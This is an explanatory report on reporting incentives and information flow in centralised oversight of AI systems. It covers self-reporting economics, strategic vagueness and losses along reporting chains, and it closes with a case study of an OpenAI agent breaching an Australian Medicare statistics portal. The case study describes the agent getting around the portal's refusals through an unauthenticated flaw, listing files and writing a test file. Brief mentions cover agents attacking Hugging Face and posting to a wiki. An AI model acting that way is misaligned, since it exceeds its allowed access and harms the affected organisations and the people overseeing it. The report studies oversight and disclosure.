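# Information flow and reporting incentives in centralised oversight of many AI systems

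## How information reaches a central overseer

In centralised oversight of AI, one body, the central overseer, supervises many AI systems or many organisations that run them. The overseer is much like a city health department responsible for several thousand restaurants. The department's inspectors can visit some kitchens each week. For the rest, it depends on complaints, calls from hospitals and what the restaurants choose to tell it.

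AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own by browsing websites, running code and using other software. They take far more steps than any supervisor has time to read, so the overseer relies on logs, automated alarms and reports. Some of the people who write the reports have something to lose by sending them. Information can also arrive late. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June 2026, and the company did not tell the agency that ran the portal until almost twelve weeks later.

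### Agencies and safety teams

Central oversight happens in two settings. In the first, a government agency supervises many companies, both developers, which train AI models, and operators, which run them. A developer that tests its own model is also its operator. In the second, a safety team inside a company supervises the many AI agents that the company runs.

A safety team can open the logs, question the engineers and stop a system, but it works for the organisation whose product is in doubt. A government agency has legal powers and is independent of the company, but can observe little directly. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) described an "inherent information deficit between industry and government" and argued that governments could not judge the risks of the most capable models without regular reports from the companies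 that build them.

An agency often relies on what a developer's safety team has learned. For example, California's law on the most capable ("frontier") models requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of those models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. If the safety team has missed something, the summary will omit it, and the agency will find out only if somebody outside the company speaks up.

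### One event, step by step

Suppose a company asks an agent to collect a supplier's prices, but the supplier's website requires a password. Without being told to, the agent finds one in an old public file, logs in and copies the price list.

An event, such as a login by an AI agent, first has to be recorded. A log, which is a time-stamped record of the agent's steps, will show the login only if the company set it up to capture that kind of action and kept it long enough for someone to look. Companies also have reasons not to do this, since storage costs money and logs of user activity raise privacy problems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that investigations would improve markedly with operational standards, and with incentives or requirements for organisations to log the relevant data and cooperate with investigators.

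Then a monitor or a person has to notice the problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes how AI providers layer their automated checks. Fast filters screen the model's inputs and outputs while it is running, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs search for patterns that the faster checks cannot detect. People still catch many problems that these layers miss. The paper cites an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents occurred in commercial services, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how often monitors would miss an agent that misuses a password.

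Someone must then decide how to classify the event. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff assess whether it qualifies as an AI safety incident, set its severity and notify the relevant internal teams. A response team then works out the root cause, scope and impact. The classification matters because the people who handle security incidents may never see the report of the password login if the first reader files it as a quirk of testing.

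The company then decides whether to tell anyone outside. Under the OpenAI framework, staff check whether the law requires the company to report and whether other outside contact is advisable, for instance under a voluntary commitment. If either is true, they assemble the facts from the investigation and send them to the authorities.

The report must then reach an agency that can use it. Kolt and colleagues say such an agency needs the security to protect sensitive information, the technical competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. They call this combination a new "muscle" that governments would have to grow, and suggest that specialised bodies, such as cybersecurity agencies, might be better recipients in their own fields than a single office that receives every report.

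Even a capable agency may have to pass a report on, because the body that receives it often can't fix the problem itself. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), California's law allows the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services to share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, and exempts the reports from public-records requests. Those recipients do not include the supplier, who could fix the problem in a minute by changing the password.

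### Four channels

The chain above starts with what the company reports about itself, but an overseer can also learn of the login in other ways.

A **self-report** is a report by a party, human or AI, about its own conduct or its own systems, such as a driver telling his insurer that he scraped a parked car. Self-reports can include context that no sensor has, such as what the engineers were trying to do, but the reporter chooses the wording and timing. For example, Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that any OpenAI employee may flag a case of "misalignment" (behaviour at odds with a model's goals, instructions or safety limits), and company investigators then assess whether public disclosure is appropriate.

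**Telemetry** is data that a system sends automatically, as a smart electricity meter does. Because nobody decides whether to report each event, nobody is tempted to stay silent about one, although someone did decide earlier what to measure. Telemetry also covers only what happens within the system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that many computing providers and AI deployers already monitor their own systems but could be unable to see the downstream effects of agents. For example, a company's data may show that an agent logged in successfully, but not that it confused an accounts clerk at a supplier.

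In an **inspection or audit**, the overseer gathers information directly. Kolt and colleagues give two models from other industries. Aviation regulators may carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and financial regulators have privileged access to new products so that they can assess the likely effect on consumers. An inspector does not have to wait for a report, but can examine only a sample. California may move in this direction. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend legal changes that would require external safety evaluators at AI companies.

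**Reports from third parties and staff** come from people who do not speak for the organisation they are reporting on. Outsiders sometimes hold the only evidence the public will see. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers; OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). California's reporting portal accepts confidential submissions from the public as well as from developers, according to Cal OES. Of the eleven AI developers whose published safety frameworks Sidhu and colleagues compared, only four explicitly described a way for staff to escalate concerns or blow the whistle, though internal practice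 may be better than the documents suggest.

### Terms

Seven more terms recur throughout the subject.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction | Any cost that follows from what someone reports or discovers, including a fine, a lost licence, a lost reputation or a training penalty for a model | A driver's premium rises after he tells his insurer about the scrape |
| Reporting threshold | The legal or internal test an event must meet before anyone has to report it | A nursery phones parents about a high fever but not about a runny nose |
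| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A roof tile lands on an empty pavement |
| Safe harbour | A rule that reduces or removes the sanction for an event its reporter discloses properly | A library waives fines for anyone who returns overdue books during an amnesty week |
| Disclosure lag | The time from an event, or from its discovery, to the moment the overseer or the affected party hears of it | A tenant finds damp in March and the landlord learns of it in May |
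| Dark figure | The number of events that happened but appear in no record the overseer can see | Bicycle thefts that the owners never mention to the police |
| Denominator | The number of runs, miles or flights against which one counts reported events; without it nobody can calculate a rate | Ten complaints mean one thing for a café with 100 customers and another for a café with 10,000 |

The dark figure and the denominator are easy to forget because a list of incidents looks complete without them. Suppose telemetry shows 50 forbidden logins and the company reported 30 of them. The overseer can now ask about the 20 missing reports, but still doesn't know the dark figure, which is the number of logins that neither channel caught. The overseer also can't judge how well the agents behave without knowing the number of runs, since 50 forbidden logins in a thousand runs is a far worse record than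 50 in a billion. OpenAI attached a similar warning to the first six reports under its misalignment framework, saying that they describe individual incidents and are not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

Near misses are another blind spot. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries formally collect reports of near misses as part of their detection systems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

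### Why a report goes missing

When an overseer hears nothing about the password login, there are four possible explanations.

- **Nobody detected it.** The log did not capture the login, or no monitor or person picked it out.
- **It fell below the reporting threshold.** The company's staff knew about the login, read the rule and concluded, correctly, that they did not have to report it.
- **Someone withheld or softened it.** The staff knew that the login met the test and kept quiet, or wrote "unexpected access" where "used another company's password" would have been accurate.
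- **It arrived and nobody acted on it.** The report sat in an unattended inbox, or reached an official who did not understand it or had no power to respond.

Even when a company reports truthfully, reporting thresholds can keep an overseer from learning about events that most people would expect it to hear about. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's law did not cover OpenAI's hack that summer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the agents' posts on the German wiki also did not fit cleanly into any of the European Union's reporting categories, because they caused no security breach and no measurable harm.

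Reporting can also fail at the receiving end, even when the reporters are honest. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that a reporting system needs ways to pick out informative reports and prevent floods of spurious ones. The same problem arises lower down the chain. Sidhu and colleagues note that a high volume of automated alerts forces human operators to spend their time checking alarms.

These four situations look identical to the overseer, but a remedy for one can be useless for another. For example, a generous safe harbour will not produce a report of something that nobody noticed, and a better monitor will not help if the agency doesn't read the reports it receives.

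Only withholding or softening reports is directly a matter of honesty, because it involves someone knowing of a reportable event and keeping the overseer from learning of it. Sanctions can still influence detection and thresholds. A company that expects a fine for whatever it finds has a reason to look less hard, by keeping fewer logs or commissioning fewer audits, and can then truthfully say it knew of nothing. It also has a reason to press lawmakers for a narrow threshold and to interpret an ambiguous one in its own favour. Economists have formally modelled this trade-off. In practice, the line between an honest reading and a softened one is hard to draw, since an employee who marks a doubtful event as "low severity" may be exercising judgment, protecting the company or both.

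Penalties for failing to report can lead companies to report too much. If a company risks punishment for reporting too little but not for reporting too much, its lawyers will advise it to send everything, and the agency has to search through all of it for the serious cases.

### What people disagree about

Researchers and officials broadly accept that overseers of AI hear too little. They differ over the main reason.

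One camp attributes under-reporting to fear of sanction and wants to protect reporters. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) gave an early version of the argument. A developer has little reason to disclose its failures if it cannot trust its competitors to disclose theirs, because it would suffer the reputational harm alone. The paper proposed that, until regulators required reporting, developers be encouraged to share voluntarily, for example through anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party. The argument establishes that companies have a motive to stay silent, but not how many reports that motive suppresses.

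Others argue that companies already know how to report and will do it promptly once delay is worse for them than disclosure. Cal OES partly agrees, stating that voluntary practice has not produced consistent and sufficient reporting from all developers and that mandatory, standardised reporting is necessary. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that Australian ministers went further after the Medicare breach and set up a task force to examine whether a crime had taken place and whether the existing law was fit for purpose.

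A third position is that detection, definitions and capacity matter more than either kind of pressure. Sidhu and colleagues identify the lack of standardised monitoring and reporting requirements as a significant gap, though their paper reviews definitions and frameworks and does not count missing reports by cause. OpenAI has also called on California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a debate about monitoring rather than fines, which is a reason to check the claim rather than dismiss it.

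These positions are less opposed than they sound, because a law can reduce the penalty for an incident while raising the penalty for hiding it. An insurer does the same when it forgives a scrape that the driver reports the same day but cancels the policy of a driver who conceals one. Reporting systems also involve choices beyond penalties and protection. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) distinguishes seven dimensions of these systems: the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, whether the harm has materialised, how the authorities enforce reporting, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

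Different evidence would support each of the three positions. If fear is the main obstacle, reports should increase when a safe harbour begins, even if monitoring does not change. If operators stay silent because the penalties for doing so are too weak, reports should increase when enforcement becomes credible. If the main problem is detection, new telemetry or audits should reveal many events that operators did not know about. An increase in reports alone does not show which explanation is right, since it could equally mean that more went wrong. To tell the difference, an overseer needs a denominator for the report count, and preferably a second channel that does not depend on the reporter's goodwill.

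## The economics of self-reporting

A company that knows its agent logged in with another firm's password can report the login or keep quiet. Economists model that choice as weighing the cost of reporting against the risk of being caught and penalised for staying quiet. The models leave a good deal out, but they show which rule changes should produce more reports and which could produce fewer.

### The reporting condition

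A company that reports is certain to pay r + c. Here r is the penalty the overseer imposes on companies that come forward, and c covers all the costs the overseer does not set, such as lost customers, legal fees and staff time.

A company that keeps quiet may pay nothing. If the overseer finds out, however, the company pays F, the full sanction for a concealed event. When the chance of discovery is p, silence costs p × F on average. A company that cares only about its average costs will therefore report if

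r + c ≤ pF

Suppose F is a fine of $1 million, the maximum under California's frontier-model law, and the company thinks the overseer has a 10% chance of finding out. Silence then costs the company $100,000 on average. The table shows how the choice between reporting and staying silent changes with the other costs.

| What the company faces | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
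|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for reporting, $60,000 in legal fees | $60,000 | 10% of $1 million = $100,000 | Report |
| A $50,000 penalty for reporting, and the same fees | $110,000 | $100,000 | Keep quiet |
| No penalty or fees, but a report loses a $2 million contract | $2 million | $100,000 | Keep quiet |
| The same contract, which the company would also lose if caught | $2 million | 10% of $3 million = $300,000 | Keep quiet |
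| As in the row above, with a 70% chance of discovery | $2 million | 70% of $3 million = $2.1 million | Report |

The prospect of losing the contract affects the company's decision far more than the fine does. If discovery brought only the $1 million fine, the company would keep quiet even if it was certain to be caught, because reporting would lose it $2 million. If discovery also cost it the contract, the company would be better off reporting only if the overseer caught more than about two in three concealed events.

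An overseer can try to change any of the four terms. It can lower r by waiving penalties, as American aviation authorities do for some people who report their own violations. It can lower c by keeping reports confidential, raise p with audits and telemetry, or raise F. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, recommends mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database for reports. Anonymity lowers c because customers cannot tell which company to leave. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favours safe harbours for outside evaluators, whose work would tend to raise p.

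The condition describes a single decision by a company that knows what happened. It leaves out repeated dealings, in which a company might report a minor event at a loss because it will need the regulator's trust next year. It also leaves out cases where staff do not realise that the event is reportable. And it assumes the company acts as one person, although the engineer who knows about the login does not pay the company's fine and may fear for her own job. The economists Angelucci and Han point out that leniency schemes for companies often shield the employees involved too, while schemes that invite employees to report are rare and do not treat the company's own sanction systematically.

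### Lower penalties for those who report

Reducing the penalty for companies that report their own violations may encourage more of them to report, but it might also make violations cheaper. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that an overseer can avoid this problem by setting the penalty for companies that report equal to the expected penalty for staying silent, or slightly below it.

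Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies skip a required safety check. The overseer examines a random 10% of the companies, at $20,000 each, and imposes a $1 million fine on every violator it finds. It spends $2 million on 100 examinations and catches about 20 violators.

Now the overseer offers a flat penalty of $100,000 to any company that admits to skipping the check. Reporting costs no more than a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, so all 200 violators report. The overseer still examines 10% of the 800 companies that reported nothing, because no company would report without that threat. That is 80 examinations, 20 fewer than before, which saves $400,000. A company deciding whether to skip the check faces an expected cost of $100,000 under either system, so the lower penalty for reporting does not encourage violations.

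Kaplow and Shavell identified other benefits of self-reporting. It lets a risk-averse company accept a known penalty instead of a small chance of a ruinous one. Early reports can also limit the damage. For example, a prompt warning about a toxic spill allows the clean-up to start sooner.

They then extended the model to violations of different severity, where a company might confess to a small one to hide a large one. In the best scheme, the overseer most often examines companies that report nothing, less often examines those that admit minor violations, and does not examine those that admit the most serious ones. Suppose the penalty is $100,000 for admitting a grave violation and $40,000 for admitting a minor one, and the maximum sanction is still $1 million. The overseer should examine 10% of the companies that report nothing and 6.25% of those that admit a minor violation. A company that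 passes off a grave violation as a minor one saves $60,000, but a 6.25% chance of paying a further $960,000 cancels the gain.

According to Kaplow and Shavell, the discount for confessing should be large when investigators have little evidence and small when the case is nearly complete. For an AI company, this would favour a safe harbour that gives less protection the later the disclosure comes.

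The result rests on several assumptions, some of which matter more than others.

- **The company knows what it did, and knows the odds.** A company that underestimates the chance of discovery will turn down a fair offer, and one that does not recognise a violation cannot confess to it.
- **Every violator faces the same odds.** In practice, a company may know that its own violation is unusually well hidden. If it puts the chance of discovery at 2%, silence costs it $20,000 on average and the $100,000 offer looks expensive. The companies that accept will tend to be those that expected to be caught.
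- **Reports are cheap to process.** In the example, each confession saves the overseer $2,000 in examinations on average, but the overseer now has to handle many cases that it would never have found. The saving disappears once a case costs more than about $2,200 to process. Kaplow and Shavell accordingly allow that the least harmful acts may not be worth reporting, which is an economic argument for a reporting threshold.
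- **The penalty is the only cost of reporting.** The basic model has no lost customers or bad press. With those costs included, the overseer has to cut the penalty further to keep the offer attractive. If they exceed $100,000 in the example, even a penalty of zero is too high.

The assumption that examinations are accurate matters less. When Kaplow and Shavell allowed for mistakes by examiners, the advantage of self-reporting grew, because without self-reporting the overseer would need more examinations to achieve the same deterrence.

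The savings also depend on how the overseer detects violations. A confession saves most when people know that something happened but not who did it, as when the supplier finds that somebody has copied its price list. It may save almost nothing when one officer watches a whole road, since the officer has to stay there for the other drivers. Similarly, an automated monitor that checks every agent's logs keeps running whether or not one agent confesses, so an overseer with good telemetry may save little by encouraging confessions, though it may still want the context that only a person can supply.

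### The incentive not to know

Both models start with a company that already knows about the event, so they leave out the temptation to avoid finding out.

Jennifer Arlen argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that a heavier corporate fine can lead a company to police its staff less. Policing deters some crimes but uncovers others, which makes prosecutors more likely to hold the company liable. A heavier fine can have this effect if the added liability outweighs the benefit of preventing crimes.

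Polinsky and Shavell found in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) that requiring manufacturers to disclose everything they know about a product's risks gives customers better information about what the manufacturers have learned, but weakens their incentive to learn about those risks. When disclosure is voluntary, a manufacturer has more reason to test because it can publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones.

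The same trade-off could affect an AI company deciding whether to monitor its agents. Suppose a monitor costs $20,000 to run and would certainly catch one forbidden login. Catching it early saves the company $30,000 in repairs, but the company must then report it and pay a $60,000 penalty and $20,000 in legal fees. Monitoring therefore leaves the company $70,000 worse off than not monitoring. If the law punishes only companies that knowingly conceal an event, the company can avoid this loss by not looking. A higher fine for concealment will not change this, because the company cannot knowingly conceal a login it never detected.

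One remedy is a duty to monitor, backed by a fine for companies that don't. If the overseer has a 10% chance of catching a company without a monitor, the fine must be more than $700,000 to make monitoring cheaper than not monitoring. Another remedy is credit for detection. If the overseer waives the $60,000 penalty whenever a company's own monitoring finds the event, monitoring costs only $10,000, and the fine only needs to be more than $100,000. The credit therefore makes the duty much easier to enforce.

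In practice the odds should be better than 10%, because an inspector can usually tell more easily whether a company keeps logs than whether it is hiding an event. But a company can technically meet the duty with a monitor that rarely raises an alarm. Outside auditors only partly solve this, since they have a reason to please a company that pays them.

These models also leave out the company's other reasons to look, such as protecting its own systems, which could easily outweigh the threat of a fine.

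### What lawyers keep out of cyber-breach reports

Interviews about cyberattacks offer some evidence of how these incentives work in practice. When hackers break into an American company, the company often hires a lawyer, who hires the technical investigators. This may bring the investigators' findings under attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep its communications with its lawyer from the other side in a lawsuit. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) uses 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others to examine how this affects the record of what went wrong.

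None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said their standard practice was to tell investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because a report "would have to document all the screw ups".

When investigators did write reports, lawyers shaped the wording. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. Several lawyers also said they were less likely to request a report when a company's security had been extremely poor. A study of only the written reports would therefore underrepresent such companies.

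Court rulings that made forensic reports easier for plaintiffs to obtain seem to have led some companies to write fewer of them. In 2020, a court rejected Capital One's claim that privilege protected a forensic report on a breach at the bank, according to Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire*. Protection has become less certain since, although Legal 500's *Data Protection and Cybersecurity* notes that several court opinions still support it. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of cases had produced written reports before the Capital One decision, and that at least 75% now produced none. Two other lawyers described a similar shift.

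The lawyers' approach to regulators fits the reporting condition well. Many said that complying with requests from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, was not worthwhile because the agency either lacked the staff to prosecute or punished companies severely whether or not they cooperated. In the condition's terms, they thought that p was low or that r was close to F. By contrast, one lawyer always complied with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial markets, because his client dealt with it on other matters and damaging that relationship would harm the client more than losing privilege. The simple condition leaves out this effect of repeated dealings.

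The interviews give less support to the idea that companies avoid knowledge altogether. Most interviewees thought the risk of creating damaging documents did not deter companies from checking their security before a breach, because preventing an attack was worth far more than avoiding such documents. Some lawyers toned down the results of those checks or kept them in draft. But an AI company may have less reason to check for problems than these companies did when the harm from its agents falls on an outsider such as the supplier.

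Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. Fear of lawsuits may not be the only motive, since some interviewees suspected that lawyers who specialise in breaches exaggerate the importance of privilege to keep control of the work. An AI company's lawyers could be even more cautious, because the company would be writing about the conduct of its own system, whereas the companies in the study were victims of hackers.

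Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege that would protect investigators' analysis of a breach even if the company shared it with an insurer or regulator. The company would still have to disclose specified forensic evidence, some of which software could collect automatically. They would not extend the privilege to checks made before a breach, because they found little sign that fear of disclosure was distorting those checks. Insurers could also apply pressure. According to the interviews, they almost never received written findings from investigators. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers of AI agents encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim.

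### Why interested parties report vaguely

A lawyer who removes the word "vulnerable" from a report makes it vaguer without making it false. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a vague message can be the most informative one that an interested party can credibly send. In their model, a sender knows a fact and sends a message to a receiver, who takes an action that affects them both. Sending the message has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, and the receiver cannot check it. When their interests differ, the sender in effect reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected incorrect statements in the original proof, but the theorem still holds.

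Suppose an operator reports the severity of an event to an overseer. Severity runs from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely. The overseer wants its response to match the severity exactly, while the operator wants a response 5 points milder, or 1/20 of the scale. For an event of severity 60, the overseer wants a response of 60 and the operator wants 55. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wants. This is the uniform-quadratic case. Lecture slides from Columbia University use the same setup, in which the receiver (here the overseer) prefers a higher action than the sender (the operator) by a fixed amount.

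Exact severity scores cannot work. If the overseer believed them, the operator would report an event of severity 60 as a 55. The overseer would learn to add 5 points, the operator would then subtract more, and the scores would soon carry no information about severity.

Broad categories can work, because understating an event by a whole category produces a response that is too mild even for the operator. Each boundary has to sit where the operator is indifferent between the two labels. The overseer knows only the label, so it responds at the midpoint of the category. For an event exactly on a boundary, the lower label brings a response that is below the boundary by half the lower category's width, and the higher label brings a response that is above it by half the higher category's width. The operator wants a response 5 points below the boundary, and the two responses are equally far from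 that target only if the lower category is 20 points wider than the higher one.

With three categories, each 20 points wider than the next more severe one, the widths must be about 13, 33 and 53 to fill the scale.

| Label | Severity of the events it covers | Width | Overseer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86.7 to 100 | 13.3 | 93.3 |
| Medium | 53.3 to 86.7 | 33.3 | 70 |
| Low | 0 to 53.3 | 53.3 | 26.7 |

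An operator with an event of severity 60 wants a response of 55. The label "medium" brings a response of 70, which is 15 points too harsh, but "low" brings 26.7, which is 28.3 points too mild. The operator therefore truthfully reports "medium".

Four categories are impossible because, even if the most severe category had no width, the other three would need 20, 40 and 60 points, which add up to 120 on a 100-point scale. A form with ten severity levels would not help, since the operator's choices among them could still convey at most three levels.

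"Low" covers more than half the scale, so the overseer cannot tell a trivial event from one of severity 50, though it can identify the most severe events fairly precisely. Where this wide category falls depends on what the sender wants. *Richer Cheap Talk* analyses the opposite case, in which the sender prefers a higher action than the receiver does and the wide category is at the top of the scale.

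Even this coarse report reduces the overseer's typical error (the root-mean-square gap between its response and the true severity) from about 29 points with no report to about 13. Reports can be finer when the operator's and overseer's interests are closer. If the operator wanted a response only 1 point milder than the overseer did, the report could have up to seven categories, but at a difference of 25 points or more it would convey nothing. The three categories in the example are an upper limit, because the theorem also allows less informative arrangements, including one in which the overseer ignores every report.

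A company that fears a harsh response to every "high" has a larger bias, and its labels convey less information. An overseer therefore has a reason to make an honest report less damaging to the company that files it, even when companies readily file one.

The model assumes that the operator knows the severity exactly and that the overseer knows the size of the operator's bias. It leaves out honest confusion, such as when an engineer writes "unexpected access" because she does not yet know what happened. The two sides also interact only once, so the operator has no reputation for accuracy to protect. Finally, nobody in the model can check the message. An overseer that can compare reports with logs and punish false ones may get more detail than the model allows.

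### Loss across levels

Small losses at each step of the reporting chain add up. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), Oliver Williamson argued that large firms lose some control at every level of management, which helps explain why firms do not grow without limit.

Suppose 100 reportable events occur. For the overseer to learn of one, somebody must record it, notice it, classify it correctly, decide to report it and deliver it to an official who can act. If 80% of the events that reach each step get through it, the number remaining falls to 80, 64, 51, 41 and finally 33. The overseer hears about only a third of the events, even though each step loses just a fifth of those that reach it.

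Perfecting a single stage raises the share of events that get through to only 41%, while raising all five stages to 90% brings it to 59%. Removing stages also helps. If telemetry bypassed two of the five and went straight to the overseer, 51% of events would get through. A second channel would also help, provided it failed for different reasons. Two independent chains that each deliver 33% of events would together deliver about 55%.

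The 80% figure is only an illustration, so the 33% is not an estimate for AI. The calculation also assumes that every event has the same chance of surviving each stage. In reality, dramatic events may pass through all five stages easily while subtle ones tend to fail at each, so the overseer could hear about nearly all the dramatic events and almost none of the subtle ones. The calculation also doesn't distinguish losses caused by fear from losses caused by error.

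It also counts only missing reports, though reports can also arrive distorted. An insurer told Schwarcz and colleagues that calls about a breach were like "a game of telephone". The investigators told the company, the company told its lawyer, and by the time the insurer heard the account, it was hard to "get straight answers to simple questions".

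## The OpenAI breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal

News that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Outsiders can date most of the steps in between from almost 100 pages of officials' emails and text messages, which the government released on 23 November 2026 at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age compiled a timeline from these documents.

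The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which researchers use to look up aggregate figures from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which administers Medicare, runs the portal. The system is old and, according to ITPro, holds no private data about individuals.

### The break-in

The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI used for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics body, then turned to the Medicare portal.

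The portal refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a way around the refusals. OpenAI later said the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without requiring an account or password. Through this flaw, the agent listed the server's files and read parts of its program code and settings. It also wrote a small test file to the server and then opened it. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords, deleted data, or kept a way to regain access.

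Published dates for the break-in differ by a day. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gave 18 June, while the released documents place it between about 4am and 5am on Friday 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time. Both dates are correct, because it was late morning on 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI's security team is based.

### The delay at each stage

All times below are Australian Eastern Standard Time.

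| Stage | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team records the break-in | 19 June, about 4–5am | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 12 August | 10 September, 2.42am | At least 29 days |
| Agency staff see the email | 10 September, 2.42am | 11 September, 2.12pm | 35.5 hours |
| The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 11 September, 2.12pm | 15 September, 5.26pm | 4 days, 3 hours |
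| The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear | 15 September, 5.26pm | 19 September | About 4 days |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days and the Australian government for nine. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, possibly earlier, so the first lag may be shorter than 54 days and the second correspondingly longer than 29.

The delay left the portal open to anyone else who found the same flaw. Services Australia took the portal offline at 6pm on 15 September, 88 days after the agent had used the flaw. For at least 29 of those days, OpenAI knew about the break-in and Services Australia did not. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Tony Burke, the Minister for Home Affairs, later said the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about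 10 hours.

### How OpenAI found the break-in

OpenAI discovered the break-in during a retrospective review of "misaligned model activity", which it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI's stored data had therefore included the event since June, but no monitor or person had identified it.

The longest delay was therefore a failure of detection. As far as the public evidence shows, nobody at OpenAI knew during those weeks that there was anything to report, so neither a safe harbour nor a fine for concealment would have led to an earlier email, but a penalty for inadequate monitoring might have.

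In October 2026, Information Age reported that OpenAI's review was examining around 50 petabytes of data with the help of the company's own AI models. As plain text, that much data would fill roughly 3,000 pages for every person alive. The work used about 7,000 GPUs, the chips that run such models, and cost more than US$500,000 a day. The search that found the Medicare breach in August may have been smaller.

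At that price, two days of searching cost more than the $1 million maximum fine under California's frontier-model law. OpenAI was paying to find incidents that it would then have to explain to the affected organisations, rather than avoiding knowledge of them. But it started looking only after the Hugging Face attack became public, when other victims might have come forward at any time. A company that isn't under suspicion has less reason to spend that much.

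By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents. This count doesn't measure how often agents break into other people's systems, because one organisation may have had several incidents, the review was still running, and "billions" is too vague a denominator for a useful rate.

The number of Australian websites known to be involved also changed as the search continued. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese named three other websites that the agent might have interacted with, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's. His deputy, Richard Marles, said those interactions appeared "entirely normal". By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state government websites. The documents released in November describe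 the visit to the institute's site as a failed attempt to get non-public data, which is hard to reconcile with Marles's description.

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, told the same parliamentary inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems and found none. Outsiders cannot tell how much weight to give that answer without knowing how much data Anthropic searched and how well it searched.

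### Why OpenAI waited after finding it

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more before it spoke to those affected. He conceded that it "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner" and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

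Some evidence supports his explanation. The email contained findings that take time to establish, including what the agent had read and whether it had reached patient records. OpenAI was also reviewing a huge number of other runs. If it had wanted to hide the breach, it might well have succeeded by staying silent. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that disclosure was at their own discretion, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters. In terms of the reporting condition, both the chance of discovery and the legal penalty for silence looked low, yet OpenAI reported the breach anyway.

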